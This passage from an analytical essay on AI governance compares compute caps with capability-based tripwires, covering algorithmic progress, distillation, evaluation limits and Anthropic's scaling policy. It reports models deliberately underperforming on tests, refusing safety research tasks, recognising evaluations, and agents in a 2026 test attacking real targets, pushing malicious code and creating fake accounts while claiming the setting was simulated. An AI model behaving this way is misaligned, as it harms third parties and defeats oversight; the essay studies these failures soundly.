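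Estimates from more recent models are mostly higher. Scher looked at models from 2023 to 2025, using an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each score, Scher tracked the least compute any model had yet used to reach it and measured how fast that minimum fell. The median decline across scores was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Scher's overall guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

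*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), another paper led by Anson Ho, instead used Meta's Llama models to estimate how much ability rises with compute alone, and attributed the rest of the improvement to better methods. This gave an estimate of sixfold a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho reviewed the evidence and made a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50.

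Controlled experiments give lower figures. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without particular improvements and extrapolated the results to larger models. They could account for gains of about 2.1-fold a year between 2012 and 2023. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined each year's public training recipe with each year's public dataset from 2019 to 2025 and found gains of 1.57-fold a year in runs of up to 10^19 FLOP.

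Differences in how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls matter a great deal for a cap. The proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP is one-thousandth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP reportedly used to train GPT-6 Astra. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, a model trained at the limit could match Astra's capability after log(1,000)/log(g) years.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in required compute | Years until 10^24 FLOP does the work of 10^27 |
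|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57-fold | 15.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 9.3 |
| Ho and colleagues | 3-fold | 6.3 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 3.9 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 3 |
| Scher, overall guess | 20-fold | 2.3 |

### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates differ partly because they count different improvements. The threefold figure covers only pre-training and stops in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length. In its review, Epoch AI estimates that the gain from early reasoning models was roughly tenfold on some science and mathematics benchmarks, so any estimate that includes this gain should be higher.

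Scher's figure also differs in that it measures how quickly developers catch up with a level that somebody has already reached. Catching up is easier than going first because followers know that the goal is possible, often know roughly how the leader got there, and can train on the leader's outputs. This rate is the more relevant one under a cap set far below the frontier, at least until capped models reach the old frontier.

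Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that Scher's method was unreliable because its results for individual scores ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year. Shah also thought it overstated progress, because developers increasingly tailor models to the benchmarks and some test questions leak into the training data. These are good reasons to distrust the 60-fold figure. But Shah agreed that threefold was too low for catching up, and predicted a fall of about 13-fold over the following year on Scher's measure.

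The scale of the experiments probably explains most of the low figures. When Gundlach and colleagues removed recent improvements from a small model, they found that most were worth less than a factor of two, and all of them together less than ten. The big exception was the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Its advantage over the older design it replaced was 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a better one, and they extrapolate that it would be 352-fold at the compute of a typical notable model in 2023. If that is right, much of the progress that seems to come from a series of new ideas comes from one old idea, the transformer, whose advantage grows as training runs get larger. The extrapolation is very long, though, from models with at most 29 million parameters to runs thousands of times larger than any in the experiments.

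Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, might substantially slow algorithmic progress. That would strengthen the case for a cap, because limiting the size of training runs would also limit the gains from better methods. But the finding gives less support to a cap at 10^24 FLOP, because their reconstruction ends at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Developers could get every gain it contains while staying far below the cap, which would block only the gains that require larger runs than it allows.

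### A fixed cap loosens every year

Genewein and colleagues break the yearly growth in effective compute into three factors: 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better methods, which multiply to a little over 11. A cap stops better hardware and higher spending from making individual runs larger, but it does not directly limit better methods. On a logarithmic scale, methods contribute 45% of the growth, so a cap by itself would cut the growth rate by slightly more than half. If methods are improving tenfold a year, they contribute 64%, and a cap would cut the growth rate by about a third.

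To keep capability from rising, regulators would have to lower the cap as fast as training methods improve. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 10^22 in a little over four years. If they became ten times as efficient each year, it would have to fall that far in two. But 16 H100s, which anyone could own without monitoring under the MIRI draft, can perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week. Lowering the legal limit much further would achieve little unless inspectors also monitored smaller clusters.

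Methods will also improve before any agreement begins. MIRI imagined an agreement starting one or two years after it published its thresholds. If methods improved threefold a year for two years, a training run at the cap would be equivalent to a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP with the original methods, still far below the largest models of 2025. If they improved 20-fold a year, the equivalent would be 4 × 10^26 FLOP, close to the compute used to train Grok 4, and most of the safety margin would be gone by the time the agreement began.

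MIRI knew about this problem when it chose the thresholds. In its explanation, it cites the threefold estimate but adds that the recent trend looks much faster, and it expects negotiators to revisit the thresholds. Given the newer estimates, 10^24 FLOP looks hard to defend for an agreement that starts in, say, 2028, at least for someone who wants the margin MIRI originally intended.

### Restricting research

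The alternative to lowering the cap over time is to stop training methods from improving, which the MIRI draft's restrictions on research are meant to do. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), another MIRI paper, argues that governments would probably need some restrictions of this kind to hold AI back for more than a few months. Barnett ranks algorithmic progress among the changes that are almost impossible to reverse. Shutting down data centers wouldn't make people forget better ways to train a model.

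*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes how governments might enforce a ban on such research. They could prohibit specific lines of research, monitor the computers and activities of AI researchers, and require developers to forbid their models from accelerating AI research in the rules that govern the models' behavior. Scher and colleagues prefer less invasive methods where possible, such as interviews, whistleblower programs and ordinary intelligence work. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The draft's whitelist would also help, since an unfamiliar technique in a training run would be evidence of illegal research.

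The case for a ban rests on the risk of sudden jumps as well as the average rate of progress. Regulators could anticipate a steady threefold improvement each year and adjust the cap in time, but they would get much less warning of a jump. Scher and colleagues point out that, by the 2024 estimate, the transformer alone cut the required compute 7.2-fold, which is about two years' progress at once.

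One objection is that the ban may be unnecessary because a cap would slow research anyway. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that many of the most important inventions came from the companies with the most of it. But a cap on individual runs doesn't limit the total spent on experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on final training runs. At a million dollars each, the remaining $4.5 billion would pay for thousands of runs at the proposed cap. (The MIRI draft is stricter than a bare cap here, since it counts a large search over training settings as a single run and requires approval above 10^22 FLOP.)

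A compute cap might even push research towards methods that undermine it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that past methods may have favored large runs because developers expected to keep scaling up, and that under a lasting limit they might find methods that make better use of small runs. Nobody has good evidence on how strong this effect would be. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a MIRI research agenda, lists as an open question whether blocking access to compute would speed up algorithmic progress. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), an earlier paper by Barnett, found that only very tight caps would slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and recommends combining caps with legal restrictions. On this evidence, a cap would probably slow research somewhat, but it would be unwise to rely on a cap alone.

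A more practical difficulty is deciding what to ban. Patel and Han found that better data improved efficiency 12-fold over six years, compared with 3.7-fold for better model designs and training recipes. Much of the gain from data came from better filtering of web pages, which does not look like dangerous research. A ban narrow enough to spare this kind of work might miss the largest source of progress, at least in small models. Patel and Han suspect that filtering matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poor data as well. MIRI says only that its draft would limit improvements in data "to some extent."

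Restrictions on research would also be hard to enforce. Barnett acknowledges that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that states may not let inspectors into classified programs. A state with no secret program would struggle to prove that it has none. If AI models become able to do the research themselves, tracking a few thousand people will no longer be enough. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and that the restrictions might have to be fairly broad within AI, although they hope for negligible damage to other fields.

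The restrictions could be useful without working perfectly. Slowing progress from tenfold to twofold a year would extend the time needed to close a 1,000-fold gap from three years to ten. But this wouldn't protect against a single breakthrough, and an effective ban on publishing could make one harder for outsiders to notice.

### Improving models that already exist

Developers can also make a model more capable after pre-training. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came from post-training alone. A cap that applied only to new models would have allowed all of that improvement.

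The MIRI draft sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, and how restrictive this would be depends on the model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that fine-tuning typically needs less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training. The limit would therefore allow any fine-tuning of that size for a model pre-trained with 10^25 FLOP, but not always for a larger one. It would also rule out the largest reinforcement-learning runs. Companies publish so little about their post-training that Epoch AI could not work out a reliable trend, and nobody outside the companies can say how much capability 10^23 FLOP of post-training would add.

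Giving a model more time to reason requires no further training. On the index Scher used, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores about 50 when it reasons before answering and 41 when it doesn't. The newer Qwen model in Scher's comparison also writes far more text per answer than the older one, so it costs more to run despite being smaller.

Each equal gain in score tends to require several times as much text as the last, but these diminishing returns are only a weak safeguard when the starting cost is low. In AISI's hardest hacking test, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, and a criminal group or a small state could afford even a hundred times that.

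Barnett points out that if a model needed a very large amount of reasoning to be dangerous, it might be dangerous only in big data centers that inspectors already monitor. Inspectors would then have to check what the models there were working on, as well as whether anyone was training a new one. A model that was dangerous with only modest reasoning would be much harder to contain, because a model that takes 10,000 or more chips to train can run on a handful.

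### Learning from a stronger model

A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI estimates that this can bring a model close to the frontier across a broad range of abilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. The reduction in compute can be much larger for a single narrow skill.

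Smaller student models copy their teachers less well. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5%, while its students with 32 billion and 1.5 billion parameters scored 62.1% and 33.8%. The gains from copying can also be much smaller on harder problems. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), a model with 3 billion parameters went from under 1% to more than 50% on school mathematics after training on the worked solutions of leading commercial models. On harder problems it reached only 12% to 16%, when training on questions and answers alone already gave 11%. *Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation* (2026) found that students of a fixed size eventually learned less as their teachers became stronger.

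Distillation is a problem for a cap because it takes so little training. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) can be enough to distill DeepSeek-R1. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a student model with 32 billion parameters would need about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a tenth of the level at which monitoring begins in the MIRI draft. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) found that distillation saves no energy once the teacher model's computation is included. A cap that counts only the student's training would miss that computation, but Aguirre's version would include it.

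Companies already use distillation on a large scale. Anthropic has accused several Chinese developers of training on Claude's outputs, and Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* puts the alleged totals at more than 3.4 million exchanges for Moonshot and 13 million for MiniMax. Epoch AI finds that the best models with freely available weights have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Distillation is probably one reason the gap is so short, but the developers' own research matters too, and nobody has separated the two effects.

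Distillation spreads existing abilities but does little to create new ones. If a worldwide cap held, small models could approach the level of the best models from before it began, but surpassing them would take new methods, further training or longer reasoning. The fastest estimates in the table therefore probably overstate how soon capped models would overtake the old frontier, because they come from a period when there was always a newer, stronger model to distill. The level capped models could reach through distillation would depend on when the cap began, since every stronger model released before then could still be distilled.

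## Whether tests on trained models would show the danger in time

A conditional policy doesn't rely on compute as a predictor of ability, because evaluators test the trained model itself. Its weak point is that the tests may not detect danger in time. They work only if evaluators bring out the model's full ability, the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere, and enough time remains to act on the result. If each condition held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all three would hold together only 73% of the time.

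### Finding out what a model can do

A model's score depends partly on the instructions evaluators give it, the software tools they connect, and how much text they let it write before it answers. In an extreme example from OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), GPT-4 solved 2.7% of one set of software problems with an early set of tools and 28.3% with a later set. Evaluators who had only the early tools would have missed about nine-tenths of the problems it could solve.

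Evaluators can also miss a model's abilities by stopping a test too soon. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) found that letting models write 100 million tokens instead of 10 million improved their results by up to 59%, with no sign of leveling off. A test result is therefore closer to a lower bound on a model's ability than a measurement of it, and evaluators can't tell how much higher the true ability is.

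Tests also become too easy. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's assessment, models have saturated Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated AI research. When every new model scores near the maximum, a test can't distinguish a slightly better model from a far better one. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence than before.

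### Low scores on purpose

A model could also hide its ability. In late 2024, Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, a safety organization, gave models an arithmetic test after letting them find out that a high score would lead developers to remove the skill. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99% to 34%.

AISI then studied whether evaluators could catch this. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Jordan Taylor and colleagues had one team prepare five models, some of which deliberately underperformed, and asked a second team to identify those. The second team could not do so reliably. Further training on the task recovered the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had underperformed deliberately.

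A conditional policy mainly requires regulators to know what a model can do, and they can learn that without settling whether it was hiding anything. But the method needs correct examples of the task, which evaluators may not have for tasks they can't do themselves.

There is little evidence that models deliberately underperform in real safety evaluations. When METR tested GPT-5 before its release, an automated review of the model's written reasoning suggested that it was unlikely to be doing so, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). The review also found many cases of cheating. This kind of check works only if the written reasoning is a reasonably accurate account of why the model acts as it does.

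### Recognizing a test

Even a perfect measure of a model's ability would not show how the model will use it. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes predicting this as a significantly harder scientific problem than measuring ability, because evaluators must work out what a model would do if it had a real opportunity to misbehave. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues used four frontier models as coding assistants in an AI lab and looked for sabotage of safety research. They confirmed no cases, but two of the models often refused safety research tasks, and evaluators learn little about sabotage from a refusal.

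A clean result is also less reassuring if the model can tell it is being tested. Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from both tests and real use. Given one from a test and one from real use, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the one from the test as more test-like 83% of the time. The figure was 92% for the human comparison group, and random guessing would give 50%.

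Anthropic looks for recognition inside the model as well as in its text. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores whether awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post, compares the published rates:

| Model | Audit transcripts in which test recognition shaped a choice |
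|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

As cheema points out, Anthropic reports neither the direction nor the size of the effect on Mythos 5.2's behavior. Without that information, nobody outside the company can tell how much to discount a good test result.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 not to act covertly, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also recognized tests more often, and recognizing a test made it less likely to misbehave. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

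### The July 2026 incident

One of AISI's own tests exposed serious misconduct by AI agents in July 2026. In a hacking exercise, the agents had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and staff had deliberately left them connected to the internet and switched off some safety filters. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the problem within about an hour. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent had targeted real people or organizations. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes the technical report's count of 19 such actions from 25 July onwards, all unsuccessful.

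*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that nine of the ten runs involved Claude Mythos 5, which AISI tested in 43 runs. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The exercise was meant to measure hacking skill, and a score for that would not have revealed this behavior. AISI found out up to three days after the activity began, because its security staff were watching the network.

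Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the researchers did not yet know when the agent understood that its actions were real. If it had honestly mistaken real people for part of a simulation, the incident would be much weaker evidence of misalignment. AISI recreated the scenario in simulation to investigate. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and justified this with invalid arguments. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) adds that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate.

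Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies. They advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. That seems right for a safety policy, because otherwise evaluators could always dismiss bad behavior by a model that recognizes tests.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replays, but they also stated more often that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of testing explains the drop in attacks. The disagreement matters because only better training would make the models safer in real use.

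Anthropic found four incidents in its own hacking tests, where a setup error had given models internet access. In one, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release did not reveal misalignment this severe. None of its earlier hacking exercises had combined mixed signs about whether the setting was real with a task that had no permitted solution. When Anthropic built such an exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

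The incidents also showed the limits of reading a model's reasoning. Anthropic at first accepted Mythos 5's repeated statements that it was in a simulation, but later concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. One of Anthropic's newer automated monitors, which reads models' reasoning, would have missed the incident because it too accepted the model's reasoning. But Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. Its new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behavior.

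### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low" in the previous report. It bases this conclusion on eight claims, the first of which is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also notes that the argument could fail if those capabilities are stronger than Anthropic believes, if they change suddenly with scale, or if models recognize tests more often than Anthropic thinks.

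In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that the risk was low. Their best guess was that it had been low as of July. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

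Limited capability stops being reassuring as models improve. If METR is right, Anthropic's models were safe in July because their capabilities were limited, which is much the same reason a training cap would make models safe. In that case, the evidence would not have been good enough to support continuing once the models' capabilities were no longer limited. If a method might give a low reading even in a dangerous situation, a low reading from it is weak support for a conditional policy.

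Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

### What outside evaluators can ask

METR's earlier and broader *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a machine-generated summary, METR did not think the agents could have made such a deployment highly robust. The same summary lists 44 documented incidents of misalignment,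 and cheating in 16% of the agents' successes on hard tasks. Monitors caught more than 80% of misbehavior in artificial scenarios.

Ajeya Cotra, who ran the project, has described how little room it left for unexpected findings. METR had to justify every piece of information it wanted to publish by its connection to misalignment risk, so it had to plan its argument before it knew the facts. It could ask whether any model reasoned in a form that people can't read, and all four companies answered no, but it could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owner whether any doors might be unlocked. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group inside METR could discuss them.

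*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify, that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to seize control, and that training may have taught models to do well on the available alignment tests. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge both the company and the evaluator.

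Anthropic has since announced, on 15 October, that six METR staff would be able to use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team, with no company veto over their risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). This addresses many of Cotra's complaints about evaluators' ability to ask questions, but does less for their ability to publish the answers, since Anthropic redacted parts of METR's November assessment.

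### How much time a warning leaves

Many dangers begin before a company releases a model. The company's staff may already be using it to write code, run experiments and help train its successor, and a thief could steal the weights. One of Anthropic's four incidents involved an internal research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5, that broke into outside systems. A test just before public release may therefore come too late. METR prefers to assess a whole company periodically, including its unreleased models.

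Analysis takes time as well. METR published the Frontier Risk Report on 19 May, about two months after its assessment period ended. The earliest of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until at least August. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the relevant ones. It then ran a wider search of 481 million.

METR's time-horizon trend can be used to estimate roughly how far models would advance during such delays. Suppose evaluators test a company's best model every three months and need two months to analyze the results, and governments need another four to enforce a stop. If a model passes the tripwire just after a test, nine months go by before development halts. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the model's horizon would grow almost sixfold over those nine months. If the evaluators also measure only half of the model's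 true horizon, the tripwire has to be at about a twelfth of the dangerous level. At the slower doubling time of 196 days, it could be at about a fifth.

These allowances depend on progress staying on trend. Cotra thinks it is hard to bound the risk confidently even over a few months, because AI that improves itself might suddenly become able to overpower governments. No fixed allowance for delay would be safe in that case.

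### Setting the tripwire early

Supporters of conditional policies can build in such allowances, and tests have often been good enough to show when abilities jump. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI's account of its April tests, reported a step up over earlier models, including a significant improvement in multi-stage simulated attacks. Evaluators don't need an exact score to notice such a change. A tripwire far below the dangerous level could tolerate considerable measurement errors.

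Unlike a training cap, a tripwire based on ability doesn't loosen when training methods improve, and it applies equally to a small model that has learned from a larger one.

The tripwire would still have to be a milestone that comes before takeover ability, such as automated AI research. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for automated research, and its experience with that threshold in 2026 is a fair test of this approach.

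METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had already judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR published this review 113 days after 15 July, slightly longer than the time horizon takes to double.

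An early tripwire is supposed to trigger while risk is still low, so the low risk does not mean the tripwire failed. But it was hard to tell whether it had been triggered. METR had extensive non-public data by then, but it reports that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to weigh it.

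## What happened when companies and governments relied on triggers

Even a reliable test is useful only if someone acts on the result. AI companies have had written policies for doing so since 2023, and the US government began to step in in 2026. Several times, a company or the government acted within days of a warning. But Anthropic also rewrote its triggers as models approached them, and it gave up its strictest commitment, which was to stop training if its safeguards fell behind.

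### How Anthropic's 2023 policy worked

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) describes it as a set of "conditional, or if-then, commitments" to bring in stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of a model's weights once the model passed a certain capability level. The policy grouped these safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely blank, although these levels, meant for models several generations away, were the most relevant to a takeover.

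Anthropic was to run a full set of tests whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, and every three months to catch improvements from post-training. The tests were supposed to give a warning while a model still had only a sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the dangerous level. If the safeguards for the next level weren't ready by then, Anthropic would not train or deploy the more capable model until they were.

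The buffer was larger than the testing interval because a model could fall just short of the tripwire at one test. By the next test, its successor might have four times the effective compute, which would put it at four-sixths of the dangerous level and leave a factor of only 1.5. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, that is about two months of progress. So in the worst case, Anthropic would have needed its new safeguards almost finished before a test showed that a model had crossed the tripwire.

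### Tripwires that moved

On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists four lapses from the policy's first year, all of which it considers minimal risk. One round of tests finished three days late. Staff replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy without updating the policy. Some tests left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. The tests in one field were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer.

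The missing buffer matters much more than the three days. Anthropic explained that it could not confidently predict how far a model was from a threshold using its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough guesses. In October 2024 it dropped the sixfold figure from the policy. An advocate of a low cap would instead conclude from the same evidence that a company unable to measure its distance from the danger needs a larger margin.

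The same revision doubled the interval for post-training improvements to six months. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the three-month schedule had forced teams to test often rather than well. AI advances fast enough to use up the safety margin between tests, so this trade is less reasonable than it would be in a slower field.

| | September 2023 | October 2024 | July 2026 (version 3.4) |
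|---|---|---|---|
| When to assess | Fourfold growth in effective compute, or three months of post-training | Fourfold growth, or six months of post-training | Risk report every three to six months, with extra analysis for significantly more capable models |
| Safety margin | Sixfold in effective compute | Informal estimates | No fixed margin |
| Ability to survive and replicate without human help | Triggers stronger safeguards | Triggers more testing and faster preparation | No separate threshold |
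| If safeguards are not ready | No training or deployment | No training or deployment | Promise to delay only in certain competitive situations |

The third row shows what happened to an early kind of tripwire. In 2023 ARC Evals (now METR) devised a set of tasks to test whether a model could acquire resources and copy itself without human help. One proposal at the time was to pause once a model passed ten of them. Anthropic's current policy contains nothing like it. The company's own autonomy benchmark used tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, and in 2024 it concluded that abilities at the level it had first considered did not require ASL-3 safeguards after all.

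Anthropic may well have been right. The best public models now have a time horizon of 27 hours on METR's harder tasks, so they would very probably set off a tripwire at two to eight hours. Yet METR's best guess is that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was still low in July, so pausing at the old benchmark would have looked premature. But any tripwire with a real safety margin will look premature when it triggers. If companies revise a tripwire whenever it seems too cautious, they will end up with little margin.

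### May 2025: acting on doubt

The October 2024 version also required Anthropic to make a positive case that each model was far enough from the thresholds, instead of waiting for a model to fail a particular test. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer make that case for biological weapons, so it switched on its ASL-3 safeguards. These included tighter security for the model's weights, as well as classifiers, which are separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers.

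Nobody had shown that the model was dangerous. Anthropic has since described a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. It therefore can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing the tests doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

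Anthropic's introduction of its ASL-3 safeguards is the best example of a conditional policy working as its supporters hope. The company treated doubt as sufficient reason to act. It helped that Anthropic could, by its own account, introduce the safeguards by itself and at reasonable cost, and that it could keep selling the model. Stopping training would have cost far more, so the episode is weak evidence that a company would stop training on the same level of doubt.

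Anthropic had also made the standard easier to meet earlier that month. Version 2.2 of its policy, effective 14 May, no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model. The company argued that criminals were more likely to get dangerous help by tricking the model than by stealing it, and that few employees could steal it. The argument is plausible, but it is hard to give Anthropic full credit for meeting a standard it had relaxed days earlier.

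### The end of the commitment to pause

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating entry-level AI research. It also said that ruling this out was getting harder and now depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy that contained the threshold.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) instead separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not promise that Anthropic will follow the recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic publishes new safety goals in a roadmap and grades its own progress towards them, but the goals are not hard commitments.

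Anthropic gave three reasons. First, thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected, so reaching one did not persuade other companies or governments to act. Second, federal policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth, and safety regulation had made little progress. Third, one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards needed at higher levels. The think tank RAND considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible", and thinks it will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have made the requirements for ASL-4 and ASL-5 easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

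These reasons rest on the argument that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Players in Barrett and Dannenberg's threshold games faced much the same problem.

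A less charitable reading is that Anthropic kept its promise to stop while doing so required no sacrifice, and dropped it when a model came close to requiring one. The timing fits that reading, but it also fits Anthropic's own account, since a company learns that a threshold is ambiguous only by getting close to it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes a broader criticism of the company's strategy of setting an example of safety from a leading position. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic draws other companies into the race towards superintelligence by racing itself, and that even the standard it wants them to copy is "woefully inadequate."

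On either reading, the policy failed in the way that matters most for choosing between a cap and a tripwire. A company wrote a rule for stopping, approached the point where it might apply, and found that it couldn't commit to following the rule on its own. A law that applied to every developer would remove the excuse about competitors, but the thresholds would still be just as ambiguous.

### What Anthropic now promises about competitors

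Version 3.4 took effect in July and was still the current one when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December. An appendix sets out when the company will hold back because of what its competitors are doing:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
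| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, and delay until it does |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table has no row for a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. A pause would matter most in that situation, which Anthropic also used to justify dropping its old commitment. The company says it would strongly consider pausing even in cases the appendix doesn't cover, but it hasn't promised to.

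The threshold for "highly capable" is also high. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress has sped up to roughly double the rate expected without AI's help, probably because of automated research. Anthropic's promises to delay therefore apply only from about the point where MIRI thinks it would be too late.

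Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July, and admits that it has been hard to make measurable. METR estimated in October that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. That is almost exactly at the threshold, and the margin of error ranges from a modest speed-up to one clearly above it.

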